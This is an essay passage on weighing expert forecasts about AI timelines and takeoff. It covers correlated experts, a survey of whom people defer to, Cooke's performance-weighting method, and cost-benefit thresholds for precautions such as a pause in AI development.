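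Experts' forecasts can be correlated even if the experts never talk and don't look at the same data. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) presents a model in which the main cause is correlation among the cues the experts rely on. One AI forecaster may look only at benchmark scores and another only at company revenues. If scores and revenues rise and fall together, so will the two forecasts.

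A listener choosing whom to consult next should therefore care about difference as well as skill. Broomell and Budescu cite a formula by Hogarth for how well the average of *J* experts will correlate with the truth:

$$R = v\sqrt{\frac{J}{1+(J-1)r}},$$

where *v* is the average expert's correlation with the truth. Two experts who each correlate 0.5 with the truth and 0.8 with each other reach 0.53 together. Replacing one of them with a weaker expert, who correlates only 0.4 with the truth but 0.2 with the other expert, raises this to 0.58. Someone who has already heard from three engineers at AI companies may learn more from a person who plans power stations than from a fourth engineer.

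#### Whom people defer to on timelines

Sam Clarke, the researcher who wrote the 2022 post, suspected that few people who state a timeline have worked one out for themselves. If they treat each other's timelines as independent impressions, they may be repeatedly counting the views of "the same (e.g.) ten people" and become much too confident.

Clarke then asked readers of two online forums whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines*, published in March 2023, reports the answers of 91 people. They most often named Ajeya Cotra and themselves, meaning their own independent impression, and each of these answers was at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices changed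 the order only slightly.

Even these few people did not form their views independently. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with Cotra's earlier report, which estimated timelines from comparisons with biology, because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Deferring to all three would therefore have given someone little more information than deferring to one.

Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of the forums' users. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and people may defer to different people now. Respondents probably answered "myself" too often, because having one's own view sounds better than borrowing one, and because they had to decide for themselves how much thought makes a view their own. One reader of Clarke's earlier post warned that people who hear "AI is so many years away, for these technical reasons" often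 believe they are judging the reasons when they are deferring to the speaker. If they then count the speaker's opinion as support for their view, they count it twice.

Another reader recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach a certain ability. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He traced the claim through a couple of them to Demis Hassabis. About a year later Hassabis turned out to be right, so believing him was reasonable, but the dozen people added almost no evidence beyond his forecast.

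Two people who exchange forecasts can become overconfident by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Anna and Ben both start at 20%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds. Anna tells Ben that she is now at 33%. He correctly combines her evidence with his own, reaches 50% and tells her so. If she treats this as his independent impression, she multiplies her own odds by four, because his have quadrupled, and arrives at 67%. Her own evidence, which she had already counted, accounts for half of that increase. Clarke suggests that people say where their number comes from, for example that they spent 30 minutes putting their own figures into somebody else's model.

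### Cooke's method of testing experts

The formulas use error rates, variances and correlations, which a listener can estimate only if the experts have answered questions he can check. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for this in the 1980s. Analysts have since used it to assess nuclear safety, the melting of ice sheets and a volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

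The experts answer the questions the analyst cares about, which nobody can answer yet. They also answer test questions from the same field, which they can't answer with certainty but whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For every question, each expert gives three values that she thinks the answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the answers.

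The analyst compares these expected shares, *pᵢ*, with the shares *sᵢ* of the *N* test answers that fell into each interval:

$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

The expert's accuracy score is the probability that someone with accurate ranges would get a *D* at least as large as hers by chance. The analyst multiplies it by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, because anyone can be accurate by giving very wide ranges. The product determines the expert's weight, but experts whose accuracy score falls below a cutoff usually get no weight.

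This method gives almost no weight to an expert whose ranges are narrow but often wrong. Suppose Rosa and Viktor each give ranges for ten test questions. The true answer falls below Rosa's range on one question and above it on another, and the other eight answers split evenly around her middle values, so her accuracy score is 0.83. Three true answers fall below Viktor's ranges and three fall above, so his score is 0.002. Even if Viktor scores three times as high as Rosa for narrowness, she gets more than 99% of the weight.

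#### How well the method works

Researchers usually can't check the forecasts that matter, so they hide some of the test questions, calculate the weights from the rest, and test the weighted group on the questions they hid. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that weighting by performance beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. With more studies available, Cooke and colleagues found that it did so in 42 of 49.

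Cooke helped run both comparisons, which used the score his method was designed to raise. Weighted groups did better because they gave narrower ranges. Their accuracy score on hidden questions was somewhat lower, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. In an earlier test on 14 studies, Robert Clemen removed one question at a time and found that weighting won in nine studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke reply that Clemen's test is biased against weighting. Removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises her weight, and the test then uses this higher weight to predict that same question.

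A listener who wants a single best estimate can get most of the gain by asking experts for ranges and averaging the resulting distributions with equal weights. Averaging only the experts' best guesses produced errors 1.46 times as large as this method did, and 1.65 times as large as averaging the distributions with performance weights. Performance weights therefore reduce the error by only a further 12%.

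The differences between experts seem to be real. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel to create imaginary experts whose scores differed only by luck. The real panel's average accuracy score was in the top 5% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas luck alone would have put it there in about two or three.

But a small number of questions can't reliably identify the best expert. A study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from different sets of 13 of those questions, seven experts each got all the weight from some sets and none from others. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* gives this sort of error as one explanation for why simple averages often do so well. With only a few settled questions about AI, a listener should keep the weights close to equal.

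#### Test questions for takeoff

A good test question should require the same judgement as part of the takeoff forecast, and we should know its answer within months. The table lists some candidates.

| Part of the forecast | Possible test question |
|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up research | In next quarter's randomised trial, how much faster will teams finish with AI than without it? |
| Whether computing power holds research back | If a team has half its usual chips for a month, how many of its planned results will it still get? |
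| Whether AI can choose research directions | Of 50 experiments that AI proposes and 50 that researchers propose, how many of each will improve the model? |
| How fast AI goes from matching experts to surpassing them | In a narrow skill the expert hasn't studied, how many months did this take? |
| How quickly factories and data centres grow | How many of the data centres due to open by June will open on time? |

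AI companies would have to run some of these experiments themselves, and they could publish the experts' scores without revealing the experimental results. Only the question about narrow skills touches on what happens beyond human level, and only by analogy. An expert could do well on every question and still be bad at combining her answers into an overall forecast. High scores would therefore justify trusting her on the individual questions, and somewhat less on the overall forecast.

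Testing experts properly takes work. Cooke's panels have averaged 11 experts and 14 test questions. Cooke and colleagues prefer interviews or supervised meetings. They advise against sending questionnaires to many experts and hoping that enough reply, which is how researchers have collected most forecasts about AI.

### Acting on a small change in credence

How far a forecast should move a listener's credence doesn't settle what he should do. A precaution is worth its cost *C* if

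$$p > \frac{C}{qL},$$

where *p* is the probability of the danger, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *q* is the share of the loss that the precaution would prevent. For illustration, suppose an uncontrolled takeoff would cause a loss of $15 trillion, and an emergency plan would prevent 1% of it, or $150 billion.

A minister thinks the chance of such a takeoff this year is 0.2%. He then hears a forecast that an expert would be three times as likely to make if the danger were real as if it weren't, so he raises his estimate to 0.6%. That is a change of less than half a percentage point, but it increases the expected saving from the plan from $300 million to $900 million. If the plan costs $600 million, the forecast makes it worth buying.

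When a precaution is cheap enough, the minister doesn't need to work out how far to trust the expert. A $100 million plan is worthwhile at any probability above 0.07%, so he should have bought it before hearing the forecast. The expert's quality matters a great deal when the measure is drastic. Suppose a pause in AI development would cost $1 trillion and prevent 30% of the loss, so that it is worthwhile only above 22%. Someone who starts at 20% would pause after hearing either expert from the first example, since the discerning one raises his estimate to 50% and even the undiscerning one raises it to 23%.

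How much better he can expect to do by listening first is the *expected value of information*, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, recommend considering before gathering data or consulting experts. Here it is the chance that the expert forecasts a fast takeoff multiplied by what he would then gain by pausing. For the discerning expert this comes to

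$$0.32\times(0.5\times\$4.5\text{ trillion}-\$1\text{ trillion})=\$400\text{ billion},$$

and for the undiscerning one to only $20 billion. Finding out which sort of expert he is dealing with would be worth a lot of money before a pause, and nothing before a $100 million plan.

One objection is that this way of deciding rewards alarming claims, because a speaker who wants the minister to buy a plan can describe a bigger disaster. If the speaker puts the loss at $1,500 trillion, the probability needed to justify the plan falls to a hundredth of what it was. Someone who warns of a modest danger may lose the argument despite having better evidence.

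Part of the reply is that the minister should question the speaker's estimate of the loss, *L*, because it is also testimony. If alarming forecasts bring funding and attention, they can become as common when there is no danger as when there is. If they do, the minister in the example would stay at 0.2% and refuse the $600 million plan. He should also count alarming claims on the other side, such as the claim that a pause would let a hostile government build superintelligence first. And an alarmist gains nothing when a plan is so cheap that the minister would have bought it anyway.

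This reply works for ordinary exaggeration, but less well for claims of unlimited loss. To resist those, his credence has to fall at least as fast as the claimed loss grows, and an honest estimate might not fall that fast. He could ignore losses above some ceiling, but then he would underprepare for any real danger that exceeds it, which might include human extinction.
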